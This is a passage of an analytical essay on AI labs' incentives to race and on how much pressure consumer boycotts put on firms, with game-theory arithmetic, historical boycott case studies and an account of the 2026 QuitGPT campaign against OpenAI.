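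### Would a decisive lead make the comparison useless?

A critic could object that no company in these industries was competing for a permanent lead. Nuclear operators mostly served their own regions, so an operator lost nothing by helping another run its reactor safely. Chemical companies and cartel members fought over market share, which a rival could win back. If the first lab to build an AI that rapidly improves itself gained a permanent lead, the others would have no later chance to punish it for abandoning restraint.

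The chance of a decisive lead makes restraint harder to sustain in the repeated game between two labs. Each lab earned 3 per period if both held back and 1 if both raced, and a lab that cheated earned 5 until its rival responded. Suppose that one period of cheating has a probability *p* of producing a decisive lead, after which the cheat earns 5 forever. Holding back is then the better choice only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5/(1 − *p*). With no chance of a decisive lead, the threshold is 0.5, as before. With a one-in-four chance it rises to about 0.67, and once the chance reaches one in two, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Two labs with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain restraint if the chance were no higher than about 44 per cent.

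These numbers leave out the danger that a race ends in disaster, which would make cheating less attractive. They also assume the true value of *p*, but labs will act on their own estimates of it. So far no leading lab has kept a large lead for long, and rivals copy each other's advances, which suggests that brief cheating would seldom be decisive. But Zuckerberg expects labs without self-improving systems to fall behind, and labs that agree with him will find it hard to trust a pact, whether or not he is right.

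The DNA moratorium is a partial counterexample to the objection. Molecular biologists were competing to be first, yet they agreed to pause a few named experiments for a short time and set a date to meet again, so nobody could have gained much of a lead by cheating. AI labs could reduce *p* in the same way, by starting with brief limits on specific kinds of training and checking compliance often enough to catch a cheat before its head start became lasting. But the biologists could rely on publication to expose cheating, whereas AI labs would need inspectors with enough access to find a hidden training run.

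## How much bargaining power do scattered customers have?

Customers can withhold money from a lab, as its investors or insurers might, without help from an inspector or regulator. A boycott uses this power as a bargaining threat. The organisers demand a change, and the firm compares the cost of making it with the profit it expects to lose by refusing.

Suppose a chatbot company has a disputed contract that earns $200 million a year, and each subscriber yields $10 a month in profit. About 1.7 million subscribers would have to stay away for a year for the lost profit to match what the contract earns. If they would come back after three months whatever the company did, it would take 6.7 million. One person who leaves for a year costs the company $120, which is less than a millionth of the contract's annual earnings.

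The company should count only the losses it could avoid by giving way. If half the customers who left will never return, dropping the contract recovers only half the lost profit, and the break-even number doubles to 3.3 million. A concession can still prevent future departures, so customers who credibly threaten to leave may have more influence than the same number who have already left for good.

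The share of customers who would have to leave also depends on the company's size. The contract is worth the same however many subscribers the company has, so the 1.7 million departures that would offset it are about a third of a customer base of 5 million but only about 4 per cent of one of 40 million. Size makes no difference if the cost of the concession rises in proportion to the number of customers. A safety measure costing $1 per subscriber per month would be worth adopting only if it kept at least 10 per cent of subscribers from leaving, whether the company had 5 million or 40 million.

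### Why anyone joins

John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, ask why people join a boycott when each is too small to affect the firm and could free-ride on the others. One reason may be that they overestimate their own influence, but people can also have good reason to join without making that mistake. In the earlier example of a million chatbot subscribers, each cancellation was expected to benefit the whole group by ten times what the person cancelling lost, so someone who cared about the others could sensibly cancel.

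*Why we Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004) studied motives during a real boycott of a European food company that was closing two factories although it was profitable. The study surveyed 1,216 adults by telephone. About 81 per cent disapproved of the closures, but only 16 per cent said they were boycotting the company, and another 17 per cent were tempted to. Olson's theory would predict that most sympathisers kept buying, but it would not easily explain the 16 per cent who said they were boycotting.

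People were more likely to take part if they thought the closures were seriously wrong and that boycotts were a proper and effective response. They were less likely to take part if they thought that they bought too little for the company to notice, that enough others would act, or that a boycott would endanger other jobs. People also joined more often if they expected to feel better about themselves or to avoid guilt and disapproval. Few agreed with the statements about social pressure, but people may not like to admit that they act to please others.

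Respondents also overestimated the boycott's size. On average they guessed that 27 per cent of customers were taking part, and boycotters guessed 40 per cent. People who gave higher estimates were more likely to join, so believing that many others were taking part seems to have encouraged people more than it tempted them to leave the boycott to others. But the survey can't show whether the belief came before the decision to join, because people who had already joined may have persuaded themselves that many others had too.

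Anger is another motive. According to Faunalytics' *What Motivates Consumers To Participate In Boycotts*, people who commented on an online boycott petition they had signed said they wanted to punish the firm as well as change its behaviour. Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* describes research on customers who join even when they can expect to lose more than they gain. These people can keep a boycott going through its difficult early days. Delacote (2011), in *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts*, thinks a boycott soon fades unless enough people join almost automatically at the start to draw in the undecided.

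### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing firm. Customers can leave (exit) or complain and try to change the firm (voice). Exit costs the firm money but leaves the reason unclear, since a subscriber may cancel over a military contract, a price rise or a better rival. Customers who complain can state their reasons, but a firm can often ignore them if they will keep paying.

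Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Unlike customers who quietly move to another chatbot, boycotters say why they are leaving and offer to return if the firm changes, which gives the firm something to gain by conceding.

Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most may leave first and stop complaining. And if every firm disappoints its customers in the same way, each loses some unhappy customers and gains some of its rivals'. Suppose some people leave ChatGPT for Claude because they think OpenAI is racing recklessly, while others leave Claude for ChatGPT because they think the same of Anthropic. Both companies could then keep racing without losing any revenue.

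### When does a firm give way?

*A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition* (Innes 2004) models a campaign group facing a large firm and a small one. The group spends money on a boycott that makes the target's product worth less to customers, for instance by making them feel guilty about buying it. The target gives in once this loss in value is at least as large as the extra cost of changing its conduct plus the cost of repairing its image. If these costs were $1 and $0.50 per sale, the boycott would have to make each purchase worth at least $1.50 less to the customer.

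The group gains more by changing the large firm, because more customers buy from it, so the group may run a boycott big enough to make that firm give way quickly. A small firm may face a weaker boycott and put up with it indefinitely, because the boycott costs it less than changing would. The group may continue that boycott anyway, to steer customers towards the large firm that has changed.

Firms can also concede before a boycott starts, if they expect it to be strong enough to force them to change, so the boycotts that do happen leave out some of the most effective threats. In Innes's data on American boycotts between 1988 and 1995, those shorter than six months tended to target the dominant firms in their industries. Innes's model predicts this pattern, though it could have other explanations. Innes also assumes away the organiser's hardest problem, free-riding, by supposing that the boycott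 creates a social ethic that leads customers to act together.

Delacote treats a boycott as a war of attrition, in which each side loses something in every period it holds out and the side that lasts longer wins. Suppose the disputed contract has three years left and is worth $600 million, and that 2 million subscribers leave, costing the company $20 million a month. The company could hold out for 30 months before its losses exceeded the value of the contract. A subscriber who loses $5 a month in convenience and values success at $50 would hold out for at most 10 months. The company would lose $600 million in that time only if 6 million such subscribers left.

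The customers who buy the most from a firm could hurt it most by boycotting, but they also give up the most. Delacote adds that people who care strongly about the environment may already buy little from a polluting firm, so their boycott would hardly reduce its sales. *Contributions of game theory to the analysis of consumer boycotts* concludes that this trade-off between power and sacrifice makes a boycott quite unlikely to succeed.

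The food company's customers partly fit this account. Frequent buyers were less likely to join the boycott. Of the 1,108 people with complete answers, 180 were boycotting. Klein, Smith and John estimate that 230 would have done so if the average respondent had bought as rarely as the lightest third of buyers, 261 if the average respondent had been as outraged as the most outraged third, and 339 with both changes. Making it easier to go without a product may help a boycott, though by these estimates only about three-fifths as much as making people angrier.

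### Bad publicity without lost sales

A boycott can also hurt a firm through people who never bought from it. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) found that firms conceded more often when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. King said in a later interview (*Do Boycotts Work?*, Northwestern IPR) that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. Many people don't change their habits even after denouncing a company, and those calling for the boycott may not be its customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, probably weren't buying much chicken already.

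King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, examined share prices after American boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005. He compared each firm's two-day return with the return predicted by its past relationship to the wider market. Across 177 cases, shares did about 0.46 per cent worse than expected. For a company worth $500 billion, that would be a fall of $2.3 billion, more than eleven times the disputed contract's annual profit. But the fall would not be a cash loss, and the price may recover.

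Continued coverage appears to do more damage. When newspapers reported on a boycott again, the share price did worse by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for each article that had already appeared since the announcement. More serious accusations may both attract more coverage and worry investors more, so the articles may not have caused the whole difference. King also studied only boycotts that a national newspaper had covered, and most received at most one or two more articles.

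Coverage may work more because managers dislike the publicity than because investors react to it. A fall in the share price predicted concessions, but the relationship became negligible once King took media attention into account. In 1997 a large Hispanic media organisation boycotted Disney over its record of hiring Latino executives. Disney's sales remained robust, but after repeated coverage it announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions.

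The share of the public with a good or very good opinion of the food company fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Boycotters were more likely than others to rate it poorly, even among people equally critical of the closures, but many non-boycotters also thought less of it.

This second channel makes good organisation more valuable than a few thousand extra cancellations. In King's data, boycotts led by large membership organisations received further coverage at about ten times the rate of those led by informal groups. Demonstrations and celebrity support also increased coverage. Highly admired companies did better on the stock market when a boycott began, but they also attracted more coverage, which could reverse this advantage.

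A boycott can also make politicians wary. *Blacklisted Businesses*, published in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, found that boycotted firms won fewer government contracts and had more of their political donations refunded. This might increase the pressure on a company boycotted for selling to a government, unless that government thought the company was being punished for serving it.

Bad publicity gives boycotters limited power because firms can counter it with good publicity. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts and found that targeted firms advertised their commitment to socially accepted values, which can dilute the negative coverage. An AI lab could respond with a new safety pledge and leave the disputed conduct unchanged. In 2017, King wondered whether boycotts had become so common that firms might do better to wait for the coverage to fade.

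### How easily can chatbot users switch?

Chatbot users have an advantage in a war of attrition, because they can often move to a similar product within minutes. If the substitute is just as good, they lose nothing by staying away and can boycott indefinitely. They lose more if their old chatbot holds years of conversations or connects to their other software. But switching is easy to reverse, so the company may win people back with a better model without changing its conduct.

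Delacote expects boycotts to work better in open markets than against monopolies. Stronger competition helps explain why boycotts are more common in the United States than in Europe, according to a similar argument published by LSE (2018). Four large companies dominate the American airline industry, which rarely faces boycotts. Only a few companies build leading chatbots too, but nearly all users can choose any of them, whereas a traveller may have only one or two airlines to choose from on a given route.

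A rival that wins the departing customers may also benefit from the threat of boycotts. *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts* (Haan, 2023) shows in a model of competing firms that a firm can gain more from a boycott of its rival than it loses from a boycott of itself. Stronger boycotts still lead firms to do more of what customers want. But if customers who want a slower race move to another lab that is racing just as hard, their money just buys chips for that lab instead.

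### Which customers would a lab miss?

AI companies differ in how much of their revenue comes from consumers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70 per cent of OpenAI's revenue came from ordinary people using ChatGPT. Reuters reported the same month that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. At those shares, a boycott that removed a tenth of consumer spending would cost OpenAI about 7 per cent of its revenue, but Anthropic no more than about 2 per cent. Both companies have grown quickly since then, so the shares may have changed.

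Even people who use the same chatbot can be worth very different amounts to the company. The table uses invented prices and costs, with the same $200 million contract.

| Who leaves | Payment per month | Cost to serve per month | Effect on monthly profit | Departures for a year that outweigh the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light subscriber | $20 | $2 | −$18 | About 930,000 |
| Average subscriber | $20 | $10 | −$10 | About 1.7 million |
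| Heavy subscriber | $20 | $25 | +$5 | No number is enough |
| Free user who sees no adverts | $0 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | No number is enough |
| Business with 1,000 users | $25,000 | $10,000 | −$15,000 | About 1,100 |

A flat monthly price partly removes Delacote's problem with heavy buyers. Light users of a chatbot give up the least by cancelling, yet they are the most profitable subscribers because they cost little to serve. The company may lose money on heavy users. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. The problem remains for developers who pay per use, since the heaviest users among them bring in the most revenue and may have to rebuild their software to leave.

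A business that cancels could do far more damage to an AI firm than a single consumer could, but consumers can't make that decision for it. A company choosing an AI supplier has to consider security, price and how well the model performs, and its managers may not share the boycotters' concerns. Employees and students can still press their own institutions to cancel. Klein, Smith and John point out that American campaigns against sweatshops began with university clothing, and that several universities soon gave in to student protests. In the table, persuading one employer with 1,000 users has the same effect as persuading 1,500 average subscribers.

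Free users have the least direct financial power. The Financial Times reported that only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users paid for it. When a free user leaves, the company saves the cost of answering their questions but loses a possible subscriber and someone it might show adverts to. At the table's prices, a free user costs $6 a year to serve. If one in twenty later subscribed for a year at the average profit of $120, the company would break even on free users. If those subscribers stayed longer, it would have a reason to keep its free users.

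AI is harder to avoid when it is built into other products. Someone who cancels ChatGPT may still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Copilot at work, and someone who wants to boycott Google's Gemini may find it in their search results or on their phone. Delacote describes a similar problem with cosmetics tested on animals, where a conscientious shopper would need a list of several hundred firms. A boycott of one named chatbot is much easier to follow, but it doesn't affect the company's other income.

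### What investors see

Losing subscribers may reduce a company's valuation more than it reduces this year's profit. If 1.7 million people cancel $20-a-month subscriptions, the company loses about $400 million a year in revenue. Investors who value it at 20 times revenue might then cut their valuation by $8 billion if they expect the loss to last. They might cut it further if they saw the boycott as a sign that growth was ending.

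Fast growth can also hide a boycott. A company with 40 million subscribers that was growing by 4 per cent a month would replace 1.7 million lost subscribers in a little over a month. Its total might barely dip, although it would have been higher without the boycott. Investors would need cancellation figures to see the damage, and an AI company need not publish them.

Customers' bargaining power also depends on timing. A company that isn't publicly traded has no daily share price for a boycott to push down, so investors' doubts hurt it mainly when it needs new money or prepares to go public. Boycotters who know when that will happen can focus on the months just before, when even a brief fall in users could be expensive for the company.

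## What have measured consumer boycotts achieved?

Researchers have used supermarket scanner data and American new-car registrations to measure how several boycotts affected sales. AI companies can keep the comparable data, their cancellation figures, private. Most boycott studies rely on indirect signs such as share prices, trade statistics or surveys, as two researchers complain in a paper described by the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War*.

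A boycott can reduce a firm's sales or win a concession from it without doing both. If the firm makes a concession, it may or may not still honour it years later.

### Cheaper cottage cheese

Cottage cheese is a staple food in Israel, where three large dairies make it. After the government lifted its price controls in 2006, the price of a tub rose from about 5 shekels to 7. On 14 June 2011, organisers on Facebook called for a boycott until the price fell back to 5. By the end of the month more than 105,000 people had joined.

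*Consumers' activism: the cottage cheese boycott* (Hendel, Lach and Spiegel, 2017) studied daily sales at 1,127 stores between January 2010 and April 2012. The average price fell by 24 per cent in two days. Sales dipped only slightly, but the paper estimated from earlier shopping patterns that people would normally have bought 30 per cent more at the new price, so the boycott reduced sales by about 23 per cent. The effect disappeared within about six weeks.

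The boycott was national, so there was no unaffected region to compare with. If shoppers normally take a few weeks to respond to a lower price, the estimate is too high. But the shortfall was larger in areas where more households had computers and internet connections, as one would expect of a campaign that spread through Facebook.

Prices were still low more than six years later, long after the customers had come back. Shoppers had become more sensitive to price, but the researchers calculated that this justified cuts of only 8 and 5 per cent for two of the brands and none for the third. Hendel and colleagues think the firms also feared public anger, lawsuits and new price controls. Tnuva, the largest dairy, refused on 24 June to cut its prices alone, then gave in after three new Facebook groups called for a boycott of all its products. Antitrust officials raided its offices in September,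 and its chair resigned a week later. In 2014 the government brought back price controls on white cheese, a close substitute, but not on cottage cheese, because its profits no longer looked unreasonable.

### Did Americans stop buying French wine?

When France opposed the invasion of Iraq in early 2003, American politicians and broadcasters called for a boycott of French wine. Two groups of economists studied supermarket sales data from the same company and reached opposite conclusions.

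Chavis and Leslie (2006), in *Consumer Boycotts*, compared weekly sales of French wine with sales of other wines in Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego. They measured the boycott's strength by the number of recent newspaper articles about it. They estimated that the boycott cut French wine sales by about 12 per cent over six months and 21 per cent in the worst week (without it, sales would have been 13 and 27 per cent higher). They found no significant effect eight months after the Iraq war began.

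*French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz, 2007) used national data on nearly 4,700 brands and found that the boycott had practically no effect after adjusting for seasonal buying and an existing decline in French wine's share of revenue. That share fell from 3.11 per cent in the sixteen weeks before the boycott to 2.55 per cent in the sixteen weeks from 27 January, but it had been declining for some time, and Americans buy more French wine around Christmas.

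The disagreement is partly about which weeks to count as the boycott. In their simpler comparisons, Chavis and Leslie counted only the eight weeks after mid-March and, unlike in their main model, didn't adjust for the holiday peak. When Ashenfelter and colleagues used nearly the same eight weeks with the national totals and their own adjustments, they also found a significant fall, of about 12 per cent. They suspected that opponents of the war had stocked up on French wine in February and so bought less in the spring. The fall was not significant in their brand-by-brand data.

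The evidence best fits a modest drop in French wine sales lasting a few months, though neither study settles the matter. Ashenfelter and colleagues found no newspaper article about the boycott before 13 February, so people were probably shopping as usual in the first two of their sixteen weeks. Their national estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 9 per cent. Chavis and Leslie's model implies that the boycott raised sales of Californian wine by almost 19 per cent, which is implausible because Californian wine outsold French wine by about 36 bottles to one in their data. A later version of their study, *Consumer boycotts* (2008), is more convincing because they checked wine from Italy and Spain, whose governments supported the war, and found no similar fall.

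The winemakers could not have met the boycotters' demand in any case, because only the French government could change its policy on Iraq. The United States was also divided over the war, and some people bought French wine to show support for France. Denmark was more united in 1995, when France resumed nuclear testing. Every Danish party signed a letter of protest, and several retailers stopped marketing French products. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite a study that found French wine sales in Denmark fell, after allowing for seasons and trends, and that the effects may have lasted until 1998.

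### Goya and Bud Light

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin American food brand in the United States, praised President Trump. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a buycott, buying Goya products to reward the company. The boycott received more attention in the press and on social media, but the buycott had the larger effect on sales.

Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used records of individual consumers' purchases to study the boycott of Goya. Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent overall and by 56 per cent in heavily Republican counties, but the overall gain disappeared within three weeks. SciTechDaily reports that the new buyers in Republican areas did not stay with the brand, and that the boycott had a modest effect in heavily Democratic counties for up to eight weeks. Latino customers,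 the core of Goya's business, did not buy less. Brand loyalty and the trouble of switching may explain why experienced customers ignored the boycott.

Bud Light's customers found it easier to stop buying the brand. In April 2023 the beer's owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, sent a personalised can to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, who promoted the beer on Instagram. Conservatives then called for a boycott. The Goya researchers later found that household purchases over the next three months were about 28 per cent lower than in the same months of earlier years. Comparing with earlier years is cruder than using a control group, since Bud Light had already been losing customers, but a slow decline would not produce such a sudden drop. The company's American revenue was still falling by about 9 per cent a year in early 2024.

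Bud Light had alienated many of its regular drinkers, who could buy Coors Light or Miller Lite from the same shelf at about the same price. The company put two marketing executives on leave and moved its advertising back towards sport and country music. But it never clearly apologised for the promotion or defended Mulvaney, so it also annoyed some of her supporters. Drinkers who had settled on another beer had little reason to return, whatever the company did.

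### Tesla's missing million

Politics appears to have affected Tesla too, even though buying a car takes more thought than buying a beer. Democrats were its best customers, and the share of Democrats with a negative view of Elon Musk rose from 28 per cent in August 2021 to 92 per cent in March 2025 in NBC polls.

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compares registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in Democratic and Republican counties before and after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. It estimates that, by April 2025, Tesla had sold 1 to 1.26 million fewer cars in the United States because of his politics, 40 to 45 per cent below what it would otherwise have sold. The loss grew over time and reached about 60 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Other makers sold 17 to 22 per cent more electric and hybrid cars as a result.

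This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its estimate depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without Musk's politics. The usual method assumes that the two kinds of county would otherwise have followed parallel trends, but before 2022 demand for Teslas was growing faster in Democratic counties. The researchers therefore tried two other methods, which gave similar results. One extends the earlier trends in a straight line. The other compares Teslas with rival electric and hybrid cars, assuming that each lost Tesla sale became a sale for a rival.

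Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that industry analysts doubted the estimate. It implies that Tesla would otherwise have sold about a million cars a year in the United States, but in its best year, 2023, it sold about 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built the extra cars. But it would also have needed buyers for them while competitors were launching new models, and enthusiasm in Democratic counties might have levelled off anyway. The evidence that Musk's politics hurt sales is much stronger than the evidence for a loss of a million cars.

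Most of these customers were not in an organised boycott. Protests at Tesla showrooms began only in early 2025, more than two years into the decline. In Hirschman's terms, customers had mostly chosen exit without voice. Investors spoke up more clearly, pleading with Musk early in 2025 to spend less time on his government role and more on Tesla (Fortune, 2025). He left the government in May, but his appointment had a legal limit of 130 days, so he might have left anyway.

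### Disney's cancelled subscriptions

Streaming subscribers can cancel as easily as chatbot subscribers. On 17 September 2025, Disney's ABC network suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, after a federal regulator threatened action. Critics accused Disney of giving in to government pressure and urged people to cancel Disney+ and Hulu. Kimmel returned to the air six days after his suspension.

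The research firm Antenna, which estimates subscriptions independently of the streaming companies, put September's cancellations at about 3 million for Disney+ and 4.1 million for Hulu. Disney+ lost 8 per cent of its American subscribers that month, up from 4 per cent in August, and Hulu lost 10 per cent, up from 5. Netflix's rate stayed at about 2 per cent, so cancellations weren't rising across streaming in general.

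If August was a normal month, about half of the cancellations, or 3.5 million, were extra. Not all of these were protests, because Disney announced a price rise on the day Kimmel returned. The two services also gained about 4.3 million new subscriptions in September. If each extra cancellation cost Disney $10 a month for three months, the company would have lost about $105 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue. Disney probably had other reasons to bring Kimmel back too, since hundreds of celebrities and several entertainment unions had protested and the company needs to work with performers.

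The quick concession also makes it hard to know how long the boycott could have lasted, because customers who had cancelled over Kimmel's suspension had no further demand once he was back.

### How often do firms give way?

Sales losses and concessions did not go together in these cases.

| Boycott | Effect on sales | Concession | Lasting change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli cottage cheese, 2011 | About 23% lower at first, recovered in six weeks | Price cut of 24% | Prices still low after six years |
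| French wine, 2003 | Disputed; perhaps 12% lower for six months | None | None |
| Goya, 2020 | 22% higher, gone in three weeks | None | None |
| Bud Light, 2023 | About 28% lower at first, still weak a year later | Partial | More cautious advertising |
| Tesla, 2022–2025 | 40–45% lower by one estimate | None clearly due to lost sales | None clear |
| Disney, 2025 | Cancellation rates doubled for a month | Kimmel returned after six days | He kept his programme |

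Bud Light and Tesla suffered the longest losses, but neither faced a demand it could easily meet. Bud Light couldn't undo an advertisement it had already run, and Tesla could hardly change its chief executive's opinions. In the Israeli and Disney boycotts, the boycotters wanted something the firms could do within days.

King's research on American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 is a better guide to how often boycotts succeed than a handful of famous cases. He estimates that about a quarter of targets made some concession. Media attention was the best predictor of a concession, but firms whose sales had been falling were also more likely to concede. A boycott may therefore work best on a firm already in trouble.

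Even a quarter is probably too high for boycotts in general, since King included only those that national newspapers covered. Suppose activists call for 1,000 boycotts and newspapers cover 100. If targets give way in a quarter of the covered boycotts but in only 1 in 100 of the others, the overall success rate is 3.4 per cent. Including firms that give in to a private threat before a boycott begins would raise the figure, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

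A concession is also easier to count than a lasting change. A firm that promises to review its policy has made a concession, but it may resume its old conduct once reporters lose interest.

### Montgomery's 381 days

Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's segregated buses for more than a year. They began on 5 December 1955, four days after police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. They had made up about three-quarters of the passengers, so the bus company lost most of its customers. But many of the boycotters had no other way to get to work, which should have made the boycott hard to sustain.

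The organisers dealt with this by providing substitute transport. Black taxi drivers charged people only the bus fare until the city enforced a higher minimum. The Montgomery Improvement Association, led by Martin Luther King Jr., then set up a carpool of about 300 vehicles with fixed pick-up points. Churches bought station wagons for it, and supporters around the country sent money.

The carpool let people hold out much longer in a war of attrition with the city. Suppose a worker will put up with $50 of inconvenience in total. She will last 100 days if walking is an inconvenience worth 50 cents a day, and 500 days if the carpool reduces that to 10 cents. As well as helping individual workers, the carpool therefore made it less attractive for the city to wait for the boycott to collapse.

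Free-riding was difficult in Montgomery because anyone on the street could see who got on a bus. Organisers also held mass meetings in churches, usually twice a week, where people heard the news, gave money and saw how many others were still taking part. The tens of thousands of boycotters belonged to congregations and neighbourhoods small enough for people to notice who was missing, unlike the members of Olson's latent groups.

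At first, the association asked only for courteous drivers, the hiring of Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and first-come, first-served seating, with Black passengers still filling the bus from the back. After the city refused, four Black women challenged segregation itself in federal court.

In April 1956, months before the boycott ended, the Montgomery bus company announced that it would stop enforcing segregation, but the city won a state court order requiring it to continue. The boycott had persuaded the company to concede, but the law did not allow it to.

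On 13 November 1956, the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that segregation on the buses was unconstitutional. The same day, a state court banned the carpool. Residents walked or shared private lifts for another five weeks until the Supreme Court's order reached the city, then returned to desegregated buses on 21 December. Without the ruling, losing the carpool might have ended the boycott. The women might also have won their case without a boycott, so the law deserves much of the credit. But the boycott kept the community organised and the dispute in the national news while the case went through the courts. The ruling also prevented the bus company from quietly reversing the change, which firms can do after most successful boycotts.

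### What goes with lasting effects?

How long customers stay away seems to depend most on whether they have close substitutes. Bud Light drinkers had many similar beers to choose from, and Tesla's lost buyers turned almost one for one to other electric and hybrid cars. Goya's regular customers were more attached to the brand. There is some support in the French wine data too, where Chavis and Leslie found the largest falls among the cheapest bottles, whose buyers may not care much which wine they get. Organisers can also create a substitute where the market doesn't offer one, as they did in Montgomery.

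Boycotts may also work better against products that people consume in front of others, as they often do with soft drinks but not with detergent. Clerides, Davis and Michis studied sales in nine Arab countries after the invasion of Iraq. Sales of American soft drinks fell in seven of them, and the fall lasted in five, but sales of American detergents fell significantly in only one. The difference could also be because American soft drinks are better known as symbols of the United States, or because a local cola may be easier to find than a local detergent.

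A single clear demand matters more for winning a concession than for reducing sales. Israeli shoppers asked for a price of 5 shekels. In the same year, American customers boycotted Bank of America and three other banks over a planned $5 monthly fee on debit cards. Hendel and colleagues report that Bank of America dropped the fee a month later. A clear demand also tells customers when they can stop, which is useful if the firm keeps its word, but once they stop, nobody is checking that it does.

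A boycott needs organisation to continue when taking part is hard. The Israeli shoppers had no established group behind them, but going without cottage cheese for a few weeks is a small sacrifice, and Facebook showed them how many others had joined. Montgomery's residents needed cars, drivers, money and regular meetings to keep their boycott going. The change lasted in Israel because dairies feared new government price controls, and in Montgomery because the city had to obey the Supreme Court.

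These cases are too few to separate the effect of one feature from another, and they are mostly famous ones. Researchers study boycotts that made the news, and those boycotts often made the news because they already looked likely to hurt the firm. Many others attract a few thousand signatures and have no visible effect on sales. A new boycott will therefore probably have a smaller effect than most of these, and its organizers might first ask whether the firm can grant their demand.

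## What did the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT change?

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, began in late January 2026 over political donations that OpenAI could not undo. Public records showed that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. Other people joined because US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was screening job applicants' résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

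QuitGPT's organisers kept the campaign simple. Another boycott that February, Resist and Unsubscribe, asked people to cancel services from nine consumer technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, and to avoid others that worked with ICE. Its organisers admitted that they still needed Instagram to spread the message. They recommended QuitGPT to people who wanted to do only one thing, saying that the most effective boycotts had been "narrow and easy".

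QuitGPT's organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the tech industry's political funds. They also want the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

### The contract that Anthropic refused

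The demand about surveillance and weapons came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic, which had been awarded a $200 million military contract in July 2025, wanted guarantees that the military would not use its chatbot, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In late February, Amodei wrote that he could not "in good conscience accede", and Trump said he would order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

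OpenAI began working on its own Pentagon deal while Anthropic was still negotiating. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites a New York Times report that Altman contacted the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, a day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. The two men had a framework within 24 hours.

Altman said he shared Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI urged the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. OpenAI did not defect, because it had promised Anthropic nothing. But Anthropic's refusal had the same weakness as a slowdown by a single lab, because a rival could take the work. A joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with fewer alternatives.

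### How many people joined?

QuitGPT's published totals grew quickly, but they did not all count the same thing.

| When | Claimed total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | More than 17,000 | Pledges from people who said they had cancelled or would cancel |
| Late February, before OpenAI's deal | More than 700,000 | People who had "joined" |
| Around 1 March | More than 1.5 million | Cancellations, posts on social media and sign-ups |
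| Early March | More than 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop using the app and shares on social media |
| Later | 4.5 million | People who had joined through social media or the petition |

Someone who shared a post but had never paid for ChatGPT could therefore count as much as someone who cancelled a subscription. Psst.org says in its introduction to the interview that the campaign mobilised over four million people to cancel. In the interview, the organisers estimate that they directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, less than 5 per cent of the people they say have joined. Psst.org did not verify either figure.

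If all 200,000 had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $48 million in revenue. That is about 0.24 per cent of OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which was roughly $20 billion when the campaign began. If they had all been on the company's $8 plan, the loss would have been $19 million.

The loss looks larger when compared with OpenAI's Pentagon contract. The original contract, signed in June 2025, was worth up to $200 million for one year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). About 830,000 people would have had to give up $20 monthly subscriptions for a year to cost OpenAI as much revenue. The organisers estimate that the boycott achieved about a quarter of that.

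The organisers also say that the cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The figure is about 31 times the $48 million in lost revenue, so the organisers probably multiplied the lost revenue by roughly the ratio of investors' valuation of OpenAI to its revenue.

### What happened to ChatGPT's users

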